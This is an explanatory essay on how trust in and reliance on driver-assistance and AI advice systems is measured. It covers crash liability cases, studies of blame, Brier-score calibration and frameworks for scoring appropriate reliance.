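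The manufacturer replied that accelerating to the set speed on an open road was normal, that the manual described the system's limits, and that a sleepy driver has a duty to rest. The dealer argued that it did not have to explain anything beyond the manual or correct ideas the driver had picked up from the media.

The court found no defect in the design, because the car met the safety standards of the time and no rule required it to keep drivers alert. But it held that the manufacturer's instructions were defective and that the dealer had failed in its duty to explain the system. It found the driver 60% responsible and the manufacturer and dealer together 40% responsible, so the two companies had to pay about $107,000 of the claim.

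The court accepted that alertness naturally declines during monitoring, but held that this did not reduce the driver's duty. That seems harsh for lapses in attention he could not have noticed, though he had noticed that he was sleepy. The court's claim that he could easily have avoided the object if he had been watching is more doubtful, because he could not see the object until the lorry ahead changed lanes. The scenario does not specify how closely his car was following, but if it was two seconds behind, he may have had little more than two seconds to see the object, understand that the car would not stop, and steer safely around it.

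In August 2025, a real jury in Miami had to make a similar division in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, the driver of a Tesla Model S dropped his phone and was reaching for it with Autopilot on when the car ran through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

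The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. The driver, who had already settled with them, testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. His testimony is the kind of direct evidence of overtrust that the Ford investigations lacked. But he gave it years after the crash, when he knew the car had not braked, and it moved some of the blame to Tesla.

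Tesla blamed the driver alone, saying that he was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road, and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. It also said that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The total of about $243 million is therefore a poor measure of Tesla's share of the fault. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, leaving Tesla to appeal.

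The driver in Katy had also pressed the accelerator, so the Miami verdict matters for the family's lawsuit there. The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver overrode the system. An important difference is that the Key Largo driver said he was relying on Autopilot, while nobody has yet established what the Katy driver expected his car to do.

The 67% and 60% figures don't measure how much a driver overtrusted a car. Causation alone can't determine them either, because if a crash required both the driver's lapse and the flaw in the car or its instructions, there is no causal reason to choose 67% over 50%. Courts must also judge how badly each party behaved, and reasonable people can disagree about that even when they agree on every fact.

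### Whom people blame

Jurors bring ordinary intuitions about blame to these cases. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied these intuitions in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) by asking people to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could step in. Either could be a human or a machine.

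In some stories, the primary driver acted correctly but the secondary driver wrongly intervened. People put more blame on the driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other stories, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it. When one of these drivers was a human and the other a machine, people blamed the machine less.

In a typical Level 2 crash, the car fails and the driver doesn't step in. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too mildly to faults in automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries could therefore regulate the cars poorly. Their conclusion assumes that the car deserved more blame than it received. One could reply that a Level 2 driver has agreed to catch the car's mistakes.

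The case for blaming a driver is weaker if the driver had little chance of catching the automation's errors. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers, Siebert and colleagues found that people recognised that automation had made it harder for a driver to prevent a crash, but still blamed the driver most. They apparently gave this difficulty little weight. An investigator who reports how many seconds a driver had to react may therefore need to explain why this matters for the verdict.

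*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, though they took account of how difficult the situation was. People therefore seem to be lenient towards the machine mainly when there is also a human at the wheel to blame. All these experiments used short written stories that supplied the facts, whereas the jurors in Miami heard weeks of evidence and had to decide which facts to believe.

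## How can the match between trust and capability be measured?

After a crash, investigators have to infer how much the driver trusted her car. Researchers can ask drivers beforehand and compare their answers with how well the car performs, but a questionnaire score and a success rate have no common unit. Suppose a driver rates her trust at 5 out of 7, and her car holds its lane on 69% of difficult bends. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 0.71, so she seems to overtrust the car slightly. But the scale starts at 1, so her rating could equally be read as four-sixths of the way up, or 0.67, in which case she seems to distrust it.

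Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that made such conversions while people used it for legal, financial and hiring tasks. The users began fairly trusting, rating their intention to trust it at 5.02 out of 7 on average. The software converted their questionnaire answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which they averaged 0.658. It set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general benchmark. It therefore classified all 15 sessions as "under-trust" before anyone had used the chatbot. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the measurement, because the benchmark didn't test the tasks people were doing.

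Cut-offs on a trust questionnaire don't show whether trust matches capability. For *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition, used either by police or for payments. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 5 and described their trust in words. The researchers matched the scores to the descriptions and labelled scores up to 2.30 "undertrust" and scores from 3.61 "overtrust". The "overtrust" range is based on people who said they trusted the technology completely, not on evidence that it deserved less trust. By these cut-offs, a driver who scored 4 would be overtrusting even a car that never failed. Beltrão and colleagues offer the ranges only as a first guide and admit that setting them was highly subjective.

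A trust score can also reflect things that a success rate leaves out. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, point out that people may assume a machine's designers meant to protect them, even if the designers never considered their safety. A researcher needs facts about the designers' aims to judge whether that part of their trust is justified. A driver's score may also reflect her confidence in herself. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that calibration depends partly on whether drivers expect to be able to regain control. Someone who gives a mediocre car 6 out of 7 may be sure she can catch its mistakes.

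### Comparing trust across conditions

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust. Researchers most often compared trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one, and took higher trust in the more reliable system as a sign of calibration. This method doesn't require measuring trust and reliability in the same units, but it can't show whether people trust either system too much or too little. Some studies found that people overtrusted poor systems and distrusted good ones, and this method could still count those people as calibrated if they trusted the good systems more.

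Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and capability, or measured how far trust moved when they changed the system's reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues consider correlations closer to the meaning of calibration, but these also miss large errors. In this example, four drivers estimate how often each of three cars will hold its lane on difficult bends:

| | Car that succeeds 50% of the time | Car that succeeds 65% of the time | Car that succeeds 80% of the time |
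|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate driver** | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| **Driver who is always too high** | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| **Driver who hardly distinguishes** | 64% | 65% | 66% |
| **Driver who overreacts** | 35% | 65% | 95% |

All four drivers rank the cars correctly, and each driver's estimates have a correlation of 1 with the success rates. Measuring how much the estimates change reveals the errors of the last two drivers but not those of the second driver, whose estimates change by the right amount but are always 15 points too high. If the drivers gave ratings from 1 to 7 instead of percentages, a researcher could not tell how much the ratings should change.

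Tests of this kind can still show that trust depends on capability, as warranted trust must, but they need a measure of trust. Benk and Sokol note that researchers typically change a system's trustworthiness and then count how often people rely on it, so the same count is used to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

The results also depend on whether reliability rises or falls. In one study in the survey, people whose system fell from perfect reliability to 80% rated it as less reliable than people whose system had always been at 80% did. When reliability rose, people's ratings did not rise as much. An experimenter who only lowered reliability could therefore conclude that people distrust automation after a change, without having tested how they respond to an improvement.

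Researchers can also get opposite results by asking at different times. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier studies of automation outside cars, one of which found that late failures damaged trust more, while the other found the opposite. The first used a questionnaire at the end, and the second added up ratings made along the way. An invented example shows how this can happen even if an early and a late failure have the same immediate effect:

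| | Eight trust ratings during a drive | Sum | Last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early failure** | 6, 6, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 42 | 6 |
| **Late failure** | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 | 45 | 3 |

The early failure looks worse when the ratings are summed because the slow recovery falls within the drive, while the late failure looks worse by the last rating because the drive ends before trust can recover. To track such changes, Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers one question aloud eight times per drive. *Trust in automated vehicles* recommends single questions only when there is no alternative, since longer questionnaires are better validated. But answering a 12-item questionnaire eight times in a 15-minute drive would distract drivers from driving.

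### Asking for a success rate

A researcher can work around the missing unit by asking drivers, "On how many of 100 bends like this will the car hold its lane?" If a driver says 80 and the car holds its lane on 70, she has overestimated it by 10 percentage points. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses people's estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of their trust, citing earlier evidence that people who underestimate its accuracy may come to mistrust it.

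Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's verdicts on 15 pictures of skin lesions. For each verdict, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust and the verdict's trustworthiness, and to estimate its accuracy. Trust and trustworthiness each averaged 70, and estimated accuracy averaged 72. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93.

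This gives some support to using estimated accuracy as a stand-in for trust. But people who answer three similar questions about the same picture may just repeat their answers, and Ventura and colleagues suspect that participants couldn't reliably tell the concepts apart. The ratings might diverge if the stakes were higher. A driver can believe that her car succeeds 99% of the time and still feel uneasy about the other 1%. In Lee and See's chain, her estimate is a belief that contributes to trust, which is an attitude.

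Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 pictures. This is weak evidence about whether people learn from experience, because participants never found out which verdicts were correct. A driver, by contrast, usually sees whether her car has stayed in its lane. Even with such feedback, her beliefs may adjust slowly, because *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites earlier findings that beliefs often lag behind a system's true performance.

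### Scoring the estimates

Once drivers state probabilities, researchers can score them as meteorologists score forecasts of rain. The usual measure is the Brier score. Before each stretch of road, a driver states the probability *p* that the car will succeed. The outcome *o* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Over *N* stretches, her score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

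Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight gives 0, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25.

Suppose two drivers meet three equally common conditions:

| | How often the car succeeds | Driver A says | Driver B says |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry road, clear markings** | 99% | 83% | 95% |
| **Heavy rain** | 90% | 83% | 85% |
| **Worn markings** | 60% | 83% | 50% |

The car succeeds 83% of the time overall, so driver A is exactly right on average. Driver B is too low in every condition. Yet over many trips, A will score about 0.141 and B about 0.118, which is better. To see why, one can split the score into three parts:

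Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

**Calibration error** is the mean squared difference between each probability a driver states and how often the car succeeds when she states it. When A says 83%, the car succeeds 83% of the time, so her error is 0. B is off by 4, 5 and 10 percentage points, so her error is (0.04² + 0.05² + 0.10²)/3 = 0.0047.

**Resolution** is the average squared difference between the overall success rate and the success rate in each group of cases with the same stated probability. A puts every case in one group, so her resolution is 0. B separates the three conditions, whose success rates differ from the overall rate of 83% by 16, 7 and 23 points, so her resolution is (0.16² + 0.07² + 0.23²)/3 = 0.0278.

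**Uncertainty** depends only on how often the car succeeds overall, so it is the same for both drivers: 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.1411.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver A** | 0 | 0 | 0.1411 | 0.141 |
| **Driver B** | 0.0047 | 0.0278 | 0.1411 | 0.118 |
| **Someone who knows all three rates** | 0 | 0.0278 | 0.1411 | 0.113 |

Driver A's calibration error is 0 because her errors cancel out in the average. She overtrusts the car by 23 points on roads with worn markings, so a researcher who reported only her calibration error would miss where she is most likely to be hurt.

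Because the Brier score squares the errors, it can't distinguish overtrust from distrust. On worn markings, B would get the same score for saying 70% as for saying 50%. Researchers therefore also need the signed difference between stated and actual rates for each condition.

The Brier score also gives little weight to errors about rare failures. In the roadworks example, the car fails once in 200 passes, and a driver should take over if she expects a failure more than once in 500. If she thinks it fails once in 1,000, her expected score is 0.004991, compared with 0.004975 for someone who knows the true rate. The scores are almost identical, but her error makes her leave the system on when she should take over.

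Luck affects the score when there are few trips. If A and B drive through each condition once, A gets the better score whenever the car handles the worn markings, which happens 60% of the time. They would need about 60 trips through each condition for B to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

### Which success rate is the standard?

The example treats the car's success rates as known, but a researcher first has to decide which trips to count. That choice can change whether the same trust is classed as overtrust or distrust. If driver A is deciding whether to use lane keeping on worn markings today, the 60% is the relevant figure. But if the researcher asked her only how often the car succeeds "in general", it would be unfair to mark an answer of 83% as wrong. The question and the success rate used to judge her answer have to cover the same conditions.

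A condition can be too narrow. If a researcher describes it so precisely that only one trip fits, the success rate is either 0% or 100%, so a driver who said 90% must be wrong, and the researcher is again grading trust by the outcome.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as a success. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a limit, which the car announces with a request to take over, and a failure, in which the car still appears to be active but doesn't respond properly. If a car handles 90 of 100 junctions, hands over with a warning at eight, and fails without warning at two, its success rate is 90% when only the junctions it handles itself count, and 98% when handovers with a warning count too. A driver who estimates its success rate at 95% overtrusts the car by the first standard and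 distrusts it by the second.

Nkusi and colleagues had 45 people use a simulated Level 2 car for five city drives each, in two studies, one with announced limits and one without. Trust and long glances away from the road developed differently when drivers met these limits. They conclude that limits "calibrate trust", but a difference between two groups doesn't by itself show that either group's trust matched the car's capability.

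When researchers compare trust ratings with several standards, one may match by chance. Ventura and colleagues compared participants' ratings with six measures of the AI system's performance. Average trust during the task was close to the accuracy they had encountered. On a longer questionnaire afterwards, their trust was closer to the system's recall, the share of melanomas it detected. The researchers warn that these matches may be coincidences. An average can also match a standard when half the participants are far above it and half far below. Researchers should choose the standard before they see the ratings, so that they don't pick the most flattering comparison.

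A software update makes it harder to choose which record to compare a driver's trust with. Suppose the old version succeeded on 950 of 1,000 stretches and the new one has succeeded on 99 of 100. The pooled success rate is 95.4%, so a driver who estimates 95% looks almost perfectly calibrated. Compared with the new version's record alone, her estimate is 4 points too low, which looks like distrust. But 99 successes in 100 are compatible with any true rate from about 94.6% to almost 100%, using a 95% confidence interval. Her estimate falls inside that range, so it is too early to say that she distrusts the new version.

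Estimates are even more uncertain when failures are rare. After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at the same level of confidence. A car that has completed 300 stretches without a failure might fail once in 100 stretches or once in a million. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000 stretches, a researcher would need about 300,000 flawless stretches in a row. If one driver puts the car's chance of handling a stretch at 99.5% and another at 99.999%, both may be consistent with everything known about the car, even though the first expects 500 times as many failures.

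### Judging calibration without a success rate

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by asking people whether their own trust is calibrated. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people in South Korea, each about an AI system of their choice. To measure calibration, Rehman used three questions about whether respondents' trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it.

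Such questions are easy to ask, and users know about situations that a researcher never sees. But the answers can't establish calibration, because Rehman did not measure how well any of the systems performed. Two people could trust the same system to very different degrees and both be certain that their level of trust was right. Self-assessed calibration also correlated with trust at 0.63. Actual calibration need not rise with trust, and for a poor system it should fall once trust exceeds what its performance justifies. Rehman acknowledges that people who trust a system may feel confident in their trust even when it is excessive. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to estimate success rates and checking whether those who feel well calibrated get better Brier scores.

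*Trust in automated vehicles* argues instead that calibration in driving research is in practice an assessment rather than an objective measurement, and that assessing it reveals more about how, why and when people use automation. One example it gives is a driver who gets ready to take over because she expects the car to ask her soon. Researchers can call this good calibration without calculating a success rate. Another, practical reason for this view is that a success rate requires a count of similar situations, and researchers don't agree on when a situation begins or ends for a driver, or which situations are alike.

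However, an assessment still depends on facts about capability. Getting ready is a sign of good calibration only if the car is likely to need help. The article's example of poor calibration, distrusting a car that drives safely and legally, also assumes that someone has established that the car drives safely. Without that step, assessors can't settle disagreements, and those who know how the drive ended may show hindsight bias. Assessment is more defensible when the assessors agree on criteria in advance and don't know the outcome, as in some reviews of medication alerts. Even then, it can identify only clear mismatches.

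### What drivers look at

Asking drivers about their trust interrupts the drive and may make them think about trust when they otherwise wouldn't. Eye tracking avoids both problems. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that people who trust automation more tend to monitor it less, so researchers treat frequent or long looks at it as a sign of lower trust. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust looked at the road and other driving-related areas more often, while drivers with high trust spent more time watching videos.

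Trust and monitoring aren't reliably correlated in automated cars. Ebinger and colleagues cite several studies that found a correlation and others that found none. This may be partly because drivers look at the road for many reasons besides doubt about the car. At Level 2, they are responsible for watching it. If the weather gets worse, a driver may look more because a crash would be more serious, even if she thinks the car is as capable as before.

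Driver-monitoring cameras complicate measurement further, because drivers might glance at the road only to silence a warning. The car that Nkusi and colleagues simulated warned drivers who had looked away for a total of ten seconds within half a minute. But after a single long glance away, a very brief look back was enough to silence the warning, as in the Ford cars. Despite this monitoring, drivers responded to silent failures in ways the researchers describe as alarming. Gaze also can't show what a driver notices, and a camera may not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, as in the Philadelphia crash.

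Time spent looking at the road, like a questionnaire score, isn't measured in the same unit as a success rate. A driver who watches the road 70% of the time doesn't necessarily expect the car to fail 70% of the time, or 30%. Gaze is more useful for comparing the same driver across conditions where her duties and the danger are the same. If she looks up just as rarely on roads with worn markings as on roads with clear ones, she may not be distinguishing between them, or she may not have noticed the wear. Asking her to estimate the car's success rate on each road would help to tell which.

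## How can reliance be measured without rewarding luck?

A driver can estimate her car's success rate well on every road and still leave it in control on the wrong ones, so researchers have to measure her reliance as well as her beliefs. Most study advice instead of driving, because a person can answer a question, see what a system recommends, and then answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies, 20 of which used this procedure.

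### Counting right and wrong choices

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. Each case then has one of four results:

| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct reliance on the system |
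| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Incorrect reliance on the system (over-reliance) |

Two scores summarise these results, and both run from 0 to 1:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in the first two rows in which she follows the advice.
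- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in the last two rows in which she keeps her answer.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice, since these can't show reliance. Older counts include them, so someone who gives a wrong answer, receives the same wrong advice and changes nothing is counted as over-relying, although she would have made the same mistake alone. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports an "agreement fraction", the share of final decisions that match the system's. If there are two possible answers, and a person and a system are each right 80% of the time with unrelated errors, they will match in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases even if the person never reads the advice.

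Neither RAIR nor RSR alone shows good judgment. A person who always follows the advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. When there are only two possible answers, someone who follows a random 30% of the advice she disagrees with has a RAIR of about 0.30 and an RSR of about 0.70. A person follows right advice more often than wrong advice only if her two scores add up to more than 1.

This matters for Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was right on half of them. Among people who received advice without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But an RSR of 71.9% means that people followed 28.1% of the wrong advice, almost the same as the 29.6% of right advice they followed. They mostly kept their own answers,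 whether the advice was right or wrong. In a second group, the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, and people followed 38.9% of right advice and 30.6% of wrong advice, which suggests a modest ability to tell them apart.

Both scores are based on outcomes, like the one in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026. Schemmer and colleagues accept that nobody can detect a system's random errors, so they describe perfect scores as a theoretical goal. Someone who always makes the best possible choice will therefore still have some choices marked "incorrect".

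### What a first answer can hide

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people making real decisions often give no separate first answer, and that giving one may make them reluctant to change it. The system may also have already influenced the first answer, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* shows.

In that study, 46 people read lists of symptoms and diagnosed each case as a cold, influenza or the tropical disease dengue fever. Each person judged 60 cases with advice from a system trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, and 60 with advice from a system trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers chose the cases so that each system was right exactly half the time.

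| | Balanced system | Dengue-heavy system |
|---|---|---|
| **RAIR** | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| **RSR** | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The researchers suggest that some people noticed the second system's bias and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. Participants may instead have rejected dengue diagnoses because the instructions described the disease as very rare and mentioned only six locally acquired cases in Europe. But dengue was over-represented in the cases they saw with the biased system. A participant who rejected the diagnosis because of the disease's rarity was using the information she had, but her RAIR fell if the case turned out to be dengue.

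As the trials went on, people using the biased system also became more likely to answer "dengue" before they saw the advice. When this shift makes a first answer match the advice, the case counts as an agreement, and RAIR and RSR both exclude it. They can therefore miss an influence that builds up over time.

### Comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address a contradiction in earlier research. People who receive a system's advice often do worse than the system alone, which suggests they should follow it more. But when researchers grade by outcome, most of the loss seems to come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should follow it less. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow a system from how well they choose when to follow it.

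Suppose a driver and her warning system have disagreed 1,000 times about whether something ahead is a hazard. One of them was right each time. In the 600 disagreements in good light, the system was right 80% of the time. In the 400 in low sun, it was right 30% of the time. She follows the system in 75% of disagreements, whatever the light, and each right decision earns one point. (Misses and false alarms count equally here, but the framework also works with unequal costs.) The calculation has six steps:

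1. **Reliance level.** This is the share of disagreements in which she follows the system. It is 0.75.
2. **Rational baseline.** This is the better of two simple policies, always following the system or never following it. Always following it scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, and never following it scores 0.40, so the baseline is 0.60.
3. **Rational benchmark.** This is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker, who knows these probabilities and chooses the better party each time. She follows the system in good light and her own judgment in low sun, and scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76. Her reliance level, 0.60, is the appropriate one. Anyone above it over-relies, and anyone below it under-relies.
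4. **The driver's own score.** In good light she is right in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of cases, and in low sun in 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 40%. Her score is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.55.
5. **Best score at her reliance level.** If she must follow the system 750 times, she should do so in all 600 cases in good light and only 150 in low sun. This would score 0.48 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.70.
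6. **The two losses.** Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 0.16, which is the most that she could gain by choosing case by case.

Reliance loss = (0.76 − 0.70) / 0.16 = 0.375

Discrimination loss = (0.70 − 0.55) / 0.16 ≈ 0.94

Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Her two losses add up to more than 1 because her score is below the baseline, so she would do better to follow the system every time.

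Grading by outcome penalizes even the ideal decision-maker. She follows the system 600 times in good light, and it is wrong 120 times. She follows her own judgment 400 times in low sun, and she is also wrong 120 times. Outcome grading would classify 24% of her choices as inappropriate, half as over-reliance and half as under-reliance. Her RAIR would be 0.80 and her RSR 0.70, although nobody with the same information could expect a higher total score.

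We can also grade each of the driver's choices without knowing how it turned out. Rejecting the system in good light lowers her chance of being right from 80% to 20%, an expected loss of 0.6 points. Following it in low sun lowers her chance from 70% to 30%, an expected loss of 0.4 points, whether or not the system happens to be right. She makes the first mistake 150 times and the second 300 times, so she loses 90 + 120 = 210 points over 1,000 disagreements. That is 0.21 points per disagreement, the gap between 0.76 and 0.55.

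The two losses don't always show what would help. Compare four drivers:

| | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal decision-maker** | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| **Follows a random 75%** | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.94 |
| **Follows a random 60%** | 0.52 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Always follows** | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

If the second driver followed the system less, she might reach the appropriate level of 60% but do worse than before. If she always followed it, she would over-rely more but score higher. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

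Schoeffer and colleagues also separate the quantity of reliance from its quality, with a method that doesn't need a person's first answer. If a system is right in 70% of two-option cases and a person follows it in 70% of them, her final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong would average 58%, like the person who matched her responses to an alarm's reliability. The quality score is where a person's accuracy falls within the possible range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

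A person with no ability to judge the advice can raise this score, and so seem to judge better, just by following less of it. She would get (58 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.3 if she followed 70% of the advice, but 0.7 if she followed only 30%. The top score also requires catching every error, including those that nobody could have foreseen.

### What changes when researchers rescore old experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three earlier experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The system alone did better than people who had its advice in almost every condition. Even the ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from also considering the human answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and the system could do better together.

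The second, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from a law school admission test and a system about as accurate as the participants. People who received the system's advice did better than either people or the system alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the system. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the system more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but lost little by doing so. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If so, telling people to trust the system less would hardly have helped, but telling them which questions it tends to get wrong might have.

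In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the advice and people who saw it from the start. In the new analysis, answering first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that people both rejected correct AI advice and followed wrong advice. The study covered more than 41,000 decisions across ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they usually stuck with their own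 answers.

Berger and colleagues propose asking a second person, who hasn't seen the advice, to break the tie. This gave better results than advice in all ten datasets. The rational baseline puts that success in perspective. The system was right in 21% of all cases while disagreeing with the person, and wrong in 13% while disagreeing. From these averages, one can estimate how often each method gave the right answer when the two disagreed:

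| How the disagreement ends | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
| **The person decides after seeing the advice** | 52% |
| **A second person breaks the tie** | 62% |
| **The system always wins** | 62% |

On average, the second person did no better than a rule of always following the system. It may still make sense to ask a person, because the law may require a human to approve the decision or the public may want one to.

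### Where the probabilities come from

In the driver's example, someone has sorted the disagreements by light and counted how often the system was right. Sorting and counting are harder when every case is different, as with hotel reviews, so Guo and colleagues calculate the benchmark in two ways.

The first version treats the recorded data as the whole truth. If no two cases are alike, the ideal decision-maker knows how each one will turn out. In the driver's example, her score would rise from 0.76 to 1.00 and every wrong answer would again count as a mistake, which brings hindsight back into the standard. The second version groups similar cases and checks the groups against data set aside for that purpose, so that the ideal decision-maker can't exploit chance patterns. Guo and colleagues mainly used the first version for the three experiments, but report that the second supports the same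 conclusions.

For a fair comparison, the ideal decision-maker should also know only what the driver could have known. If the driver had no way to learn that low sun affects the system, her best strategy would be to follow it every time, which would score 0.60. She would then have a reliance loss of 1 against the benchmark of 0.76, even though she had made no mistake.

The framework also assumes that people choose between two answers, their own and the system's. Benk and Sokol object that it works only when somebody has already settled the options and goals, which was not true of their hiker in the fog. Hullman and colleagues argued in 2025 that studies without a formal definition of a good decision should count as mainly descriptive, but Benk and Sokol think this excludes the most interesting situations. They may be right, but nobody can say that a person relied too much without being able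 to say what a better choice would have been. For a driver, one can often extend the framework by adding options such as slowing down, if someone can estimate their results.

A single crash provides too little data for most of these calculations. With one decision, a driver's reliance level can only be 0% or 100%, and discrimination can't be measured. Records from other cars might show how often the system fails in low sun, and investigators could then estimate the expected loss from following it in those conditions. But they would also need to know how often drivers are right in low sun without the system, and whether this driver disagreed with it.

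### When there is no right answer to count

Outcome grading is even harder with chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a language model's answer can be partly right, and that advice on a relationship may have no agreed right answer. They also had language models search 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database for cases in which people relied on AI without adequate checking. This definition is based on what people did rather than how it turned out, but the database consists of things that went wrong, so it leaves out people who were equally careless but lucky.

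*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers can't design a separate outcome measure for every use, from planning trips to writing papers, and instead looks for signs of over-reliance in how people interact with the model. Such signs could reveal carelessness that did no harm. But researchers have to validate them, and if they do so only by checking whether people accepted wrong answers, luck affects the result again.

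*Offloading Score* (2026) measures reliance by comparison with a counterfactual workflow. It treats reliance as excessive at levels where people tend to score below 0.33 on later questions about the work. The measure's correlation with those scores was −0.145, stronger than the −0.101 of the best older measure, but it explained only about 2% of the variation. Some people relied heavily on the tool and still scored well, apparently because they were using it to learn. The measure no longer depends on whether the advice was right, but its cut-off depends on another outcome, how well people answer the questions, and the correlation is too weak to be a good basis for calling any one person over-reliant.

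None of these measures shows how much a person trusts a system, although Benk and Sokol point out that researchers often use the same counts to measure calibrated trust. Suppose the driver in the example estimates that her system is right in 30% of disagreements in low sun, so her trust matches its capability. If she still follows it three times out of four, she relies on it too much, but a researcher who only counted her choices might call this overtrust.
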